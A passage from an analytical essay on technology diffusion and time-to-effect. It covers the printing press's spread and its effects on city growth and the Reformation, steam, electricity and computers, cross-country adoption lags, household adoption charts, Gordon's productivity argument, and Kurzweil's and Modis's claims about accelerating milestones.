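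The 205 cities with a press were 11% of the historic cities in the countries concerned, but they included 60 of the 100 largest. Among the 454 cities whose populations we know for both 1500 and 1600, those with a press held 58% of the people. Printing therefore took about 45 years from the first Bible to reach the towns where half of Europe's city dwellers lived. This is a generous measure of spread, because perhaps nine Europeans in ten lived outside cities, and a press in a town did not mean that its residents bought books.

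Printing at first spread about as fast as a few trained men could travel. Nearly all the first printers were Germans who had learned the trade in Mainz or from someone who had, and no one is known to have published instructions for casting type until 1540. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most printers had to find a backer. Guilds and governments mostly left them alone. The spread seemed quick to people at the time. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* quotes Werner Rolewinck, who in 1474 praised the "rapid diffusion" of printing for opening "a treasure house of wisdom and knowledge".

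The popular figure of 20 million volumes by 1500 is much less certain than the count of towns. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* reports estimates from eight million to more than twenty million, all of which multiply a number of editions by an assumed number of copies. More than 28,000 editions survive in at least one copy, and nobody knows how many have been lost. A 1935 tally reached 20,047,000 books by assuming 500 copies of each of 40,095 editions. Another scholar assumed 250 copies and got ten million. Even for the surviving editions alone, raising the assumed print run by 100 copies adds 2.8 million books to the total.

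Contracts, prefaces and account books record the print run for about 250 editions, roughly 1% of those known. These runs average just under 600 copies, but many were large commissions from churches and governments, and according to the census they shouldn't be used to estimate other print runs.

The most widely used series of book production estimates comes from Buringh and Van Zanden's *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009). They assumed that a typical print run grew from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500, and estimated that roughly 12 or 13 million books had been printed by then, compared with about five million manuscripts copied over the whole century. They regard their figures as low estimates, so 20 million is possible but near the top of the range. Our World in Data quotes them as saying that by 1550 Western Europe was producing some three million books a year, more than all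 the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century.

Book production was growing long before Gutenberg, though. Buringh and Van Zanden estimate average growth of around 1% a year over thirteen centuries, driven at first by monasteries and later by universities and lay readers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* fits one exponential trend to their data before the press and another after it. The doubling time falls from 104 years to 43, so annual growth rises from about 0.7% to 1.6%.

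The research group also looks for discontinuities, which are jumps in a trend, and measures each by how many years of earlier progress it equals. It finds jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, as print sped up book production. But it also finds jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, when scribes copied every book by hand. The early data points are a century apart, so a steady rise within a century can look like a jump.

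Real book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, but in the Netherlands they took another three centuries to halve. The cost of copying fell much further. In 1483 a Florentine press charged three florins for 1,025 copies of a work that a scribe would have copied once for one florin, a 341-fold difference per copy. Book prices fell less than this probably because they also covered paper, binding, transport and unsold copies. The starting price is uncertain. AI Impacts notes that the English series has only 32 prices from before 1450, and that part of the longer decline may have come from paper replacing parchment.

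### Cities with presses and cities without

None of these figures shows whether print changed how people lived or worked. Dittmar tried to find out by comparing cities. Income records for individual cities don't exist, so he used population instead. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so they grew only when migrants came, and migrants usually came for work.

Between 1500 and 1600, the 135 cities with an early press and a known population grew by 0.27 log points on average, or 31%. The other 319 grew by 0.07 log points, or 7%. (Growth of *x* log points multiplies a population by exp(*x*).) The two groups already differed, since printers preferred large towns. After adjusting for size, country, ports, rivers, universities, capitals, Roman origins and the security of property, Dittmar estimates the advantage at 0.19 log points, so a city with an early press ended the century about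 21% larger than a similar city without one. His main result, that print cities grew 60% faster, refers to their rate of growth, not their final size. Between 1400 and 1500, the print cities had no clear growth advantage.

Printers might still have picked towns that were about to boom for other reasons. To address this, Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument, something that affects whether a city got a press but should not otherwise affect its growth. Doubling the distance lowered a city's chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points and its growth by about 0.02 log points. If distance affected growth only through presses, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of one press, about 0.5 log points. With unrounded figures Dittmar gets 0.58, enough to make a city nearly 80% larger.

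This second estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29, so the 95% range runs from a city 1% larger to one more than three times as large. One of the supporting checks is also weak, because cities near Mainz may already have been growing faster before printing. Dittmar reports no significant relationship between distance from Mainz and growth in that earlier period, but his estimate for 1400–1500 is −0.05, larger in magnitude than the −0.03 for 1500–1600, and it is not significant only because it is less precise. On the other side, an earlier version of this check, which compared cities within countries, pointed weakly the opposite way, and distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg has no significant effect when used in place of distance from Mainz.

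Nearly all of the growth advantage of cities with early presses was in ports. Among port cities, an early press is associated with 1.39 log points of extra growth, a fourfold difference in size. Among inland cities the figure is 0.10 and could easily be zero. Dittmar's explanation is that merchants in ports had the most use for the hundreds of textbooks on interest, exchange rates and bookkeeping that printers sold to merchants, starting with an arithmetic book from Treviso in 1478. This is plausible, but a fourfold difference seems too large to attribute to textbooks, and the comparison includes only 16 ports with presses and 29 without.

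Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming print cities did not simply draw migrants from other cities. Yet economists have found no effect of printing on national income or productivity. The economic historian Gregory Clark called the overall effect "unmeasurably small" because books were such a small part of the economy. If households spent 0.2% of their income on books, a two-thirds fall in price over fifty years would save them about 0.13% of income, which is too little to detect in any historical series.

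Wider benefits, such as better-trained merchants, would have been larger but mostly local. Books were heavy and easily damaged, and carrying them 360 kilometres raised their price by about a fifth. Print also did economic harm by helping to spread the religious quarrels behind the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), which emptied many German cities. Over the three centuries to 1800, print cities grew only 7 log points (about 7%) more than other cities, before adjusting for other differences between them.

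### Print and the Reformation

The effect on religion is easier to date. Martin Luther published his objections to the Catholic Church in 1517, and by 1520 his thirty publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Historians have argued for centuries about whether the Reformation could have happened without the press. The economist Jared Rubin tested the connection with city data and the same instrument, distance from Mainz. The published version, Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, concludes that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The working paper of the same title, Rubin (2011), shows how the effect changed:

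| Year | Added chance of being Protestant |
|---|---|
| 1530 | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 28.7 points |

Rubin thinks the effect faded because politics came to matter more and presses reached other cities. The early figure is more useful for timing because it indicates a large effect on institutions within 75 years of the first printed Bible.

Distance from Mainz is a less convincing instrument for the Reformation than for city growth. Many cities near Mainz belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, where weak central rule left towns unusually free to choose their religion, and 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Distance from Mainz may therefore partly reflect political freedom, though Rubin controls for many differences between cities. Cologne stayed Catholic although it was one of the Empire's main centres of early printing. In *Reformation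 and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall accept that print was crucial in Germany in Luther's first years but doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere.

The effect of the press also depended on what people printed. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold) examined the content of books printed between 1454 and 1600. Business textbooks were associated with city growth, and Protestant works with changes in city institutions. Competition between printers helped predict which kinds of book a city produced.

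One study used the deaths of printers, which have little to do with a city's prospects, to test whether competition was a cause or just a sign of a lively town. *New media, competition and growth* uses a similar method for more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities. When an owner died early, his firm printed much less, but newcomers entered the trade and the city's total output rose and stayed higher. The date of a town's first press is therefore a poor guide to when print began to matter there.

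### When readers could rely on print

Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic case that printing had fast and deep effects in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), where she called the change an unacknowledged revolution. Scribes introduced new errors with every copy, whereas a printer could gather corrections from readers and issue a better edition. Print also gave scholars in different countries the same words, diagrams and tables to argue about. One of her examples is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who as a young man in the 1560s could compare tables based on Ptolemy with tables based on Copernicus and see that both were wrong.

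Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that people, rather than the press itself, made texts reliable, and that this took a long time. Readers in seventeenth-century London could not assume that a book was complete, that its named author had written it, or that two copies matched. Even well-placed authors could lose control of their work. Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published John Flamsteed's star catalogue in 1712 against his wishes, and Flamsteed later burned most of the copies. In Johns's view, readers came to trust print because of booksellers' reputations, trade registers, licensing and learned societies.

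Early books support Johns on this point. An edition of a work by Gregory the Great printed in Rome in 1475 carried the boast that three men had made 300 copies in three months. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* reports the same boast in a Venice edition of 1480 and a Paris edition of 1495. The later printers had copied the sentence accurately, but it was almost certainly false of their own editions. In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, the media scholar Jeff Jarvis says that people at first distrusted print because anybody could publish a pamphlet, and that print became commonplace only around 1600.

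Much of the disagreement depends on what people wanted print for. Rubin answers Johns by pointing out that the Reformation needed rapid copying, and a pamphlet could win converts even if its text was careless. Astronomers, however, needed numbers they could trust. The first scientific journals date from 1665 and England's first copyright law from 1710, so the institutions that made print dependable came 200 to 250 years after Gutenberg's Bible. Eisenstein's examples show that some scholars benefited much sooner, but they were experts who could check a table for themselves.

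### Why Arabic-script printing came late to Istanbul

The Ottoman Empire shows how long people can leave a working technology unused. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by about 1493, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, ran the first press there for Turkish in Arabic script. He got the sultan's permission in 1727 and published his first book in 1729. Presses had by then been operating in the city for well over two hundred years, so ignorance of the machine cannot explain the delay.

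One explanation for the slow Ottoman adoption of printing is that sultans relied on religious scholars to justify their rule, and those scholars had little reason to welcome a machine that would weaken their control over texts. The permission to print granted in 1727 fits this explanation because it excluded religious books, which had the most readers. Calligraphers and copyists also had a living to protect. Many accounts instead attribute the delay to a ban by Sultan Bayezid II in 1485, supposedly renewed by his successor in 1515, but this explanation has less support. No one has produced the text of either order, and some historians doubt that they existed.

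Low demand was also part of the reason. Few Ottoman subjects could read, and copyists already supplied most of those who could, which made printing less profitable. Cursive Arabic script made it harder too, because it needs several hundred pieces of type. Müteferrika printed only 17 titles, and about a third of the copies were still unsold when he died in the 1740s. Arabic-script printing became common in the empire only in the nineteenth century, when the state wanted textbooks, manuals and newspapers. The script and the shortage of readers mattered, but rulers, scholars and schools strongly influenced both the supply of books and the demand for them. Europe's 45 years therefore show the pace under light regulation, with a church and universities eager to buy.

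### Print's four measures

Writing took about 5,200 years to reach the point at which half the world's adults could use it unaided, and print took about 500. Using either one unaided requires being able to read, so both reached that point in the same year, and print took less time only because it started later. Any later invention that required literacy would have the same advantage over writing.

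The table counts from the first printed Bible in 1455 unless it gives another date.

| Measure | Central figure | How far it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Gap since writing | 4,750 years | 3,400 years, if writing means full sentences and print means woodblocks |
| Development time | 16 years, from 1439 | Over 400 years from Bi Sheng's type; somewhat more than 16 if others perfected the casting |
| Spread time | 45 years, to towns with half of Europe's city dwellers | 274 years to the first Turkish book from Müteferrika's press; about 500 to half the world's adults |
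| Time to effect | 75 years, to a large effect on cities' religion | 45 to 145 years for city growth; over 200 for scientific journals; no visible effect on national income |

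## Timing steam power, electricity and computers

Records are much better after about 1800. Governments and companies counted ships, telegrams and kilowatt-hours every year, so economists can measure how steam power, electricity and computers spread, whereas historians have to infer how print did. Most countries now get new technologies much sooner than they once did. Within the United States, though, new products have not spread steadily faster since the 1920s, and a major technology still takes decades to raise output.

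### When a technology reaches a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the best-known estimates of how long technologies take to reach different countries. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. The estimated adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its adoption in a particular country, averages 45 years.

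Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of later growth. In their model, use grows very fast just after adoption, because each new version of the technology adds a lot to the few already there, and then settles down to a steady trend. The working paper of the same title, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives the equation:

m = β1 + y + β2·t + β3·[(μ − 1)·ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)]

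Here m is the logarithm of the amount in use, such as tons of shipping, t is the year, y is the logarithm of GDP and y − l is the logarithm of GDP per head. T is the year of adoption, and the lag is T minus the year of invention. The constant β1 allows for differences in how much of a technology countries use, while the values of μ and α come from other research. Every term except ln(t − T) follows income or a straight line, so any remaining bend in the curve must come from that term.

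Suppose one country adopted the telephone in 1900 and another in 1940. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), so in 1950 it is 0.02 for the early adopter and 0.10 for the late one. By 1960 the slopes are 0.017 and 0.05. The late adopter's extra growth has halved in ten years, while the early adopter's has fallen by a sixth. A quickly flattening curve therefore indicates recent adoption.

Comin and Hobijn fit the equation to American data first, then assume that β2 and β3 are the same everywhere. They date the invention of steamships to an American patent of 1788 and estimate adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Each estimate is the year that best fits the later growth of the country's fleet, not the year its first steamship arrived. Nearly a third of all cases gave impossible estimates, with adoption more than ten years before invention,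 usually because the data were noisy or began too late. They calculate the average lag from the two-thirds of cases that gave plausible and reasonably precise estimates.

Lags have fallen a long way. For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years sooner on average. The slope is almost the same before and after 1950, so computers and post-war trade can't have started the trend. (An earlier paper by Comin and Hobijn, with fewer countries, had found a marked increase in the rate of diffusion after the Second World War.)

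Some of this fall is an artefact of the data, which end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn need more than ten yearly observations for each country, and they date the internet to 1983, so no country could show an internet lag of more than about ten years. A country that went online in 1998 has too few observations and is left out of the average. The limit for steamships is about two centuries. But the technologies invented before 1950 had a century or more to reach late adopters, and their lags fell at nearly the same pace, so much of the speed-up is probably real.

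A fall of 4.3 years a decade can't continue for long, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge. The internet's average lag is only about six years, so at that rate the lag would reach zero for anything invented after the late 1990s. A percentage decline makes more sense. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) study 25 technologies in 139 countries and find that lags shrank by 0.76% for each year later a technology was invented in Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and by 1.06% elsewhere. At those rates the lag halves every 91 years in the West and every 65 years in other countries. Their fitted lags fall from 37 years in the West and 79 elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820 to 11 and 14 years for one invented in 1983.

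The lags also depend on what counts as the invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the estimates to 31 technologies. Some of its average lags follow.

| Technology | Starting point | Average lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Invention, 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | Power station, 1882 | 49 |
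| Solar power | Laboratory cell, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | Large turbine, 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | Common network rules, 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch, 2009 | 2 |

Solar power looks slower than the telephone because its spread is timed from the laboratory, decades before panels were cheap enough for most buyers. In the terms used for the soil reader and the tractor, the solar figure includes a long development time, while the 4G figure, timed from when the product went on sale, includes almost none. A 4G network is also largely an upgrade of existing masts by existing companies. The table is therefore weak evidence that digital technologies in general spread twenty times faster than physical ones.

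### Arriving sooner but used less

Countries also differ in how much they use a technology once they have it. A company with one lorry and a company with a thousand are both adopters, but the second can move far more freight. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic curve when the measure includes how heavily each adopter uses them.

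Comin and Mestieri call this the intensity of use and measure it after allowing for income, so a poor country doesn't score low merely because it buys less of everything. Average intensity across all countries in the sample is 47% of the Western level, but only 27% for cars. The gap between Western countries and the rest is wider for newer technologies, growing by about 0.5% for each later year of invention. The fitted intensity outside the West is 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and about a quarter for one invented in 1983.

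Poorer countries therefore get new technologies sooner than they used to but make relatively less use of them. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the two trends in adoption account for about three-quarters of that increase, with slow arrival contributing most in the nineteenth century and low use contributing most in the twentieth.

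Mobile networks may be an exception. Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones. But they measure 4G use by the number of people living within range of a signal, including people with no phone. Coverage is even weaker evidence of reliance than a survey asking who has ever tried a product.

### Steam's eighty years

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, steam contributed little to British economic growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

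Crafts's method, growth accounting, splits the growth of output per worker into parts. One part comes from giving each worker more steam engines, weighted by the share of national income that goes to the engines' owners. Another comes from steam power getting cheaper. For example, Crafts (2003) puts the yearly cost of one horsepower at £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. British industry used 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years, that is only about 0.05% a year.

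Steam spread slowly because for a long time it was expensive for the power it delivered. In 1830, when steam caught up with water power in Britain, firms had installed only 160,000 horsepower of steam engines, which made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Engines before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and his burned 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 in the mid-nineteenth century, but textile mills couldn't run them economically until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

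Railways were quicker than stationary steam engines. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital equalled 30% of GDP. Crafts finds that the combined contribution of railways and stationary engines peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. He puts the delay after Watt at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity in the United States. Neither figure includes spillovers, such as the benefits of larger factory towns, but for steam these probably came after 1850 too.

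The 80 years would be nearer 140 if counted from Thomas Newcomen's engine, which was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Newcomen's engine is the proper starting point for measuring time to effect because it was the first usable product. Historians usually start with Watt because his engine was the first that suited factories as well as mines.

### Factories rebuilt around the motor

The economic historian Paul David explained electricity's slow start in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). Economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and he wanted to show them that electric power had once been just as disappointing.

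A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned iron shafts running the length of each ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned even when only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built upwards and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine.

Electric power replaced this system in stages:

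1. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Most factory owners who bought electric motors at first used one to replace the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts.
2. From the 1890s, many owners gave each group of machines its own motor with a short shaft. This saved some power but left the work organised much as before.
3. In the early twentieth century, and mainly after the First World War, they fitted a motor to each machine. They could now use light single-storey buildings, set out the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

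Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about a quarter in 1909, just over half in 1919 and roughly four-fifths in 1929. Most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War and trace it to a new kind of factory built around electric power.

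Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. A steam-driven mill that still worked was worth keeping until it wore out, electricity was expensive at first, and few engineers or architects knew how to design a plant without shafts. Most of the delay came from replacing buildings and training people, so a better motor would not have shortened it much.

Electricity was one of several causes of the acceleration. Immigration from Europe collapsed after 1914 and wages rose, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. Assembly lines were also spreading in the same years. David found that growth in the use of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration between the 1910s and the 1920s. Industries that were improving for other reasons may also have bought more motors, so half is probably an upper estimate.

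### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while businesses were buying many computers. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

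Growth then doubled to about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the initial acceleration to making computer equipment more efficiently and using more of it. Retailers and wholesalers, who had reorganised their warehouses and ordering around computers, made some of the largest gains. After 2004, growth fell back to roughly its old rate.

Nicholas Crafts thought the long wait before the surge had been exaggerated, although the pattern looks like David's story again. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) argues that information technology was already contributing a lot to growth before 1995, and that the real puzzle is why economists had expected more so soon. His steam paper puts that contribution at 0.68% a year for 1974–90, more than steam contributed in any period. About 0.2 points of it may come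 from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines, but the rest is still substantial. A technology can add to growth for years without a visible acceleration if growth from other sources is slowing down.

| Technology | From first commercial product | From a later breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, to about 1850 | 138 years (Newcomen, 1712) | 81 years (Watt, 1769) |
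| Electricity, to about 1920 | 38 years (power stations, 1882) | 32 years (alternating-current motor, 1888) |
| Computers, to 1995 | 44 years (UNIVAC, 1951) | 24 years (microprocessor, 1971) |

The time to a measurable effect falls from steam to electricity to computers if we count from a later breakthrough, but if we count from the first commercial product, it falls sharply after steam and then rises slightly. Either pattern could be an accident, since there are only three technologies. But if Crafts is right about the 1970s and 1980s, computers had a measurable effect on output within about 30 years of the first commercial machine.

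### Household charts and "50 million users"

Most people encounter the claim of faster adoption in a chart. In Kurzweil's version, "Mass Use of Inventions" from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), each invention spread faster than the one before it. The telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans, radio 31, television 26, the personal computer 16, the mobile phone 13 and the World Wide Web 7.

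The regular pattern depends on the choice of dates and inventions. Kurzweil dates radio to 1897, when Guglielmo Marconi was sending Morse code. Michael Cox and Richard Alm, in *Myths of Rich and Poor* (1999), start about nine years later and get 22 years, which would make television slower than radio. They also list the microwave oven at 30 years and the video recorder at 34, dating both from the 1950s. Adding either product would break Kurzweil's pattern.

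A fairer comparison counts from when the public could first buy each product or service. The table gives the years from then until half of American households had each technology, except for the mobile phone, which is measured by subscriptions per person.

| Technology | Reached half | Years from invention | Years from first public offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1946 | 70 (1876) | 68 (1878) |
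| Radio | 1931 | 34 (1897) | 11 (1920) |
| Television | 1954 | 28 (1926) | 13 (1941) |
| Personal computer | 2000 | 27 (1973) | 23 (1977) |
| Mobile phone | 2002 | 29 (1973) | 19 (1983) |
| Internet at home | 2001 | 18 (1983) | 10 (1991) |

Adoption times fall almost steadily when counted from invention. When counted from the first public offer, they fall once, between the telephone and radio, and then vary between 10 and 23 years without a trend. Radio spread about as fast in the 1920s as the internet did in the 1990s, and the personal computer spread more slowly than either. American factories stopped making television sets during the war, and counting from 1946 would cut television's time to eight years. Most of the speed-up from radio through television to the internet was in development time, which fell from 23 years to 15 and then to 8. The last figure depends on dating the internet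 to 1983 rather than 1969, when its forerunner, the ARPANET, went live.

Price explains much of the variation. A family bought a radio once and listened for free, whereas a telephone needed a wire to the house and a monthly payment. During the Depression, the share of American households with a telephone fell from about 41% in 1930 to 31% in 1933, while radio ownership kept rising. The first hand-held mobile phone in American shops cost nearly $4,000, which partly explains why it took 19 years.

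Another popular chart counts the years each technology took to reach 50 million users. The usual figures are 75 for the telephone, 38 for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet. The last three appeared in a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce, which counted the internet's years from when it opened to the general public. Counted in the same way, from the start of regular broadcasting, radio took about ten years. About 12 to 14 million American households had a set in 1930, with about four people in each, which makes some 50 million listeners. In *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), the computer scientist Gisle Hannemyr traced the figures back through their sources and concluded that the internet's early growth was much like that of radio and television.

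A fixed number of users is also easier to reach in a larger population. Fifty million people were nearly half of all Americans in 1920 but 15% in 2020. The same number was about 3% of the world's population in 1900 and is about 0.6% today. A new product could therefore reach 50 million users much sooner than an older one did, even if its share of the population grew no faster.

Newer versions of the chart add social networks, mobile games and ChatGPT, which are free services running on phones, computers and networks that people already have. Meta's Threads passed 100 million accounts within five days of its launch in July 2023 because anyone on Instagram could join with an existing account, but daily use fell by more than half within weeks. The telephone company, by contrast, had to put up poles to connect its customers. A fair comparison would either add the decades spent building the internet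 and selling smartphones to Threads' time, or compare Threads with a service that ran on the telephone network, such as the speaking clock.

Now that billions of people carry connected devices, a new service can reach them almost at once, which was impossible in 1900. Smartphones reached half of American adults within about six years of the first iPhone, faster than anything in the table, although most buyers were replacing another mobile phone. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Kurzweil's. Products that use existing networks now spread much faster, but those that need new equipment, wiring or buildings do not show a steady speed-up.

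### Gordon's special century

None of these measures captures how much a technology changes people's lives. The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed American life far more than the decades since. An ordinary family in 1870 carried its water in and its waste out, burned wood or coal for heat, and travelled no faster than a horse unless it took a train. By 1940 most homes had electric light, running water and an indoor toilet, and by 1970 nearly all did. In Gordon's view, someone from 1870 would have been lost in a 1940 kitchen, though someone from 1940 could manage in a modern one. Many of these changes, such as getting running water, could happen only once.

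The statistics show the same pattern. Gordon estimates that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, rose by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about a third of that rate from 1970 to 2014. US life expectancy at birth rose by about 21 years in the first half of the twentieth century and 9 in the second. If he is right, people have adopted new technologies quickly since 1970, but the way they live has changed more slowly than before.

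A common reply is that GDP leaves out most of the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered Americans money to give up search engines for a year, the median person wanted more than $17,000. But GDP also missed a great deal in earlier periods, including much of the value of clean water and lower child mortality. Chad Syverson calculated that by 2015 the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion a year in output, far more than most estimates of the value of uncounted digital services.

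Syverson's work on electricity gives Gordon's critics a better argument. American productivity grew in two waves as electric motors spread, with a slow period from about 1924 to 1932 in between, so a pause after the first gains from computers doesn't show that the gains are exhausted. This weakens Gordon's forecast of continued slow growth more than his account of the past. But the pause after 2004 has lasted much longer than the eight-year pause during electrification.

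The best reply to Gordon is that his special century was special mainly for rich countries. About one child in seven worldwide died before the age of five in 1970, and about one in 27 in 2020. Hundreds of millions of people got electricity, piped water or a first telephone in those fifty years, so life probably changed more for most of humanity after 1970 than in the century before. But apart from the mobile phone, the technologies responsible were largely the ones on Gordon's list, and many were already a hundred years old when they reached these people.

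## Testing whether the gaps between milestones are shrinking

If we date language to 135,000 years ago, writing to 3200 BCE, print to Gutenberg in 1450 and AI to OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, the gaps in the popular series are about 130,000, 4,650 and 570 years. The first gap is about 28 times as long as the second, and the second is about 8 times as long as the third.

The table shows how the gaps change with a different date for language or with more inventions on the list.

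| List | Gaps, in years |
|---|---|
| Language 135,000 years ago, writing, print, ChatGPT | 130,000; 4,650; 570 |
| The same, with language 50,000 years ago | 45,000; 4,650; 570 |
| The same, with language 500,000 years ago | 495,000; 4,650; 570 |
| First list plus the telegraph (1844) and computer (1951) | 130,000; 4,650; 394; 107; 71 |
| The same, plus the telephone (1876), radio broadcasting (1920) and World Wide Web (1991) | 130,000; 4,650; 394; 32; 44; 31; 40; 31 |

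Each gap is shorter than the one before it under any plausible date for language, but how steadily the gaps shrink depends on the date chosen. With the latest date, they shrink by factors of 10 and then 8, which looks like a regular speed-up that someone could extrapolate. With the earliest date, the factors are 106 and 8, so the shrinking slowed down a great deal.

Adding inventions changes the result more. With the telegraph and the computer on the list, each gap is still shorter than the one before, but the last is shorter by a factor of only 1.5. If we also add the telephone, radio and the web, the gaps since 1844 show no trend. Adding the alphabet (about 1850 BCE), paper (about 100 CE) and woodblock printing (about 700 CE) divides the time between writing and Gutenberg into gaps of roughly 1,350, 1,950, 600 and 750 years. The last of these is not much longer than the 570 years from Gutenberg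 to ChatGPT.

If someone placed the short list's two middle dates at random in the past 135,000 years, each gap would be shorter than the one before it one time in six, because three gaps can be ordered in six ways. The gaps would shrink by factors of at least 28 and 8 only about once in 7,000 tries. But people chose these events because they already thought them important, so a proper test needs a much longer list.

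### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil offers a reason why the gaps should shrink. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that any evolutionary process speeds up, and he counts technology as one, along with biological evolution. His mechanism has three parts:

1. People use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. The rate of progress therefore grows exponentially.
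2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the exponential growth rate itself rises.
3. Any particular method eventually runs out of potential. Someone then finds a different one, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift, and growth continues.

His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by 2001, even as engineers moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This series has a fixed unit, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which events were important. But it covers only one industry, which has improved unusually fast.

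For technology as a whole, Kurzweil claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every ten years. This is the source of his well-known forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. If the rate doubles smoothly, the progress made in T years, measured in years at the starting rate, is

progress = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

For a century, this gives 14.4 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. We get Kurzweil's larger figure if we apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same shortcut reproduces his claim that a century of progress would take 25 years, whereas with smooth doubling it would take 30. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about whether the rate doubles every decade.

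Kurzweil supports his claim of a doubling every ten years with rough examples. The first technologies, such as sharp edges and fire, took tens of thousands of years, a paradigm shift in 1000 CE took a century or two, and one in 2001 took a few years. Going from 150 years to three over a millennium is a fiftyfold speed-up, or one doubling about every 180 years. A doubling every decade also could not have lasted long, because a shift that took three years in 2001 would have taken about 3,000 years at the 1901 rate. Kurzweil avoids the contradiction by saying that the acceleration is itself accelerating. His ten-year figure then depends on the last few decades, when it is hardest to tell which changes will later look like paradigm shifts.

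At his rate, a shift that took three years in 2001 should take about six months in 2026. Nobody can check this without an agreed list of paradigm shifts.

### Modis's milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis made a list of milestones, which Kurzweil used for a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. The "singularity" is a future time when technology changes too fast for people to follow. Modis thinks his list is evidence against a singularity.

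In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in a journal in 2022, Modis (2024) reviews the method he had introduced twenty years earlier. He collected major events from 13 sources, including a list by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He then grouped events that fell close together and averaged their dates. This produced 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a 1995 milestone that combines the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Writing shares a milestone with the wheel, and the printing press shares one with the Renaissance, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method.

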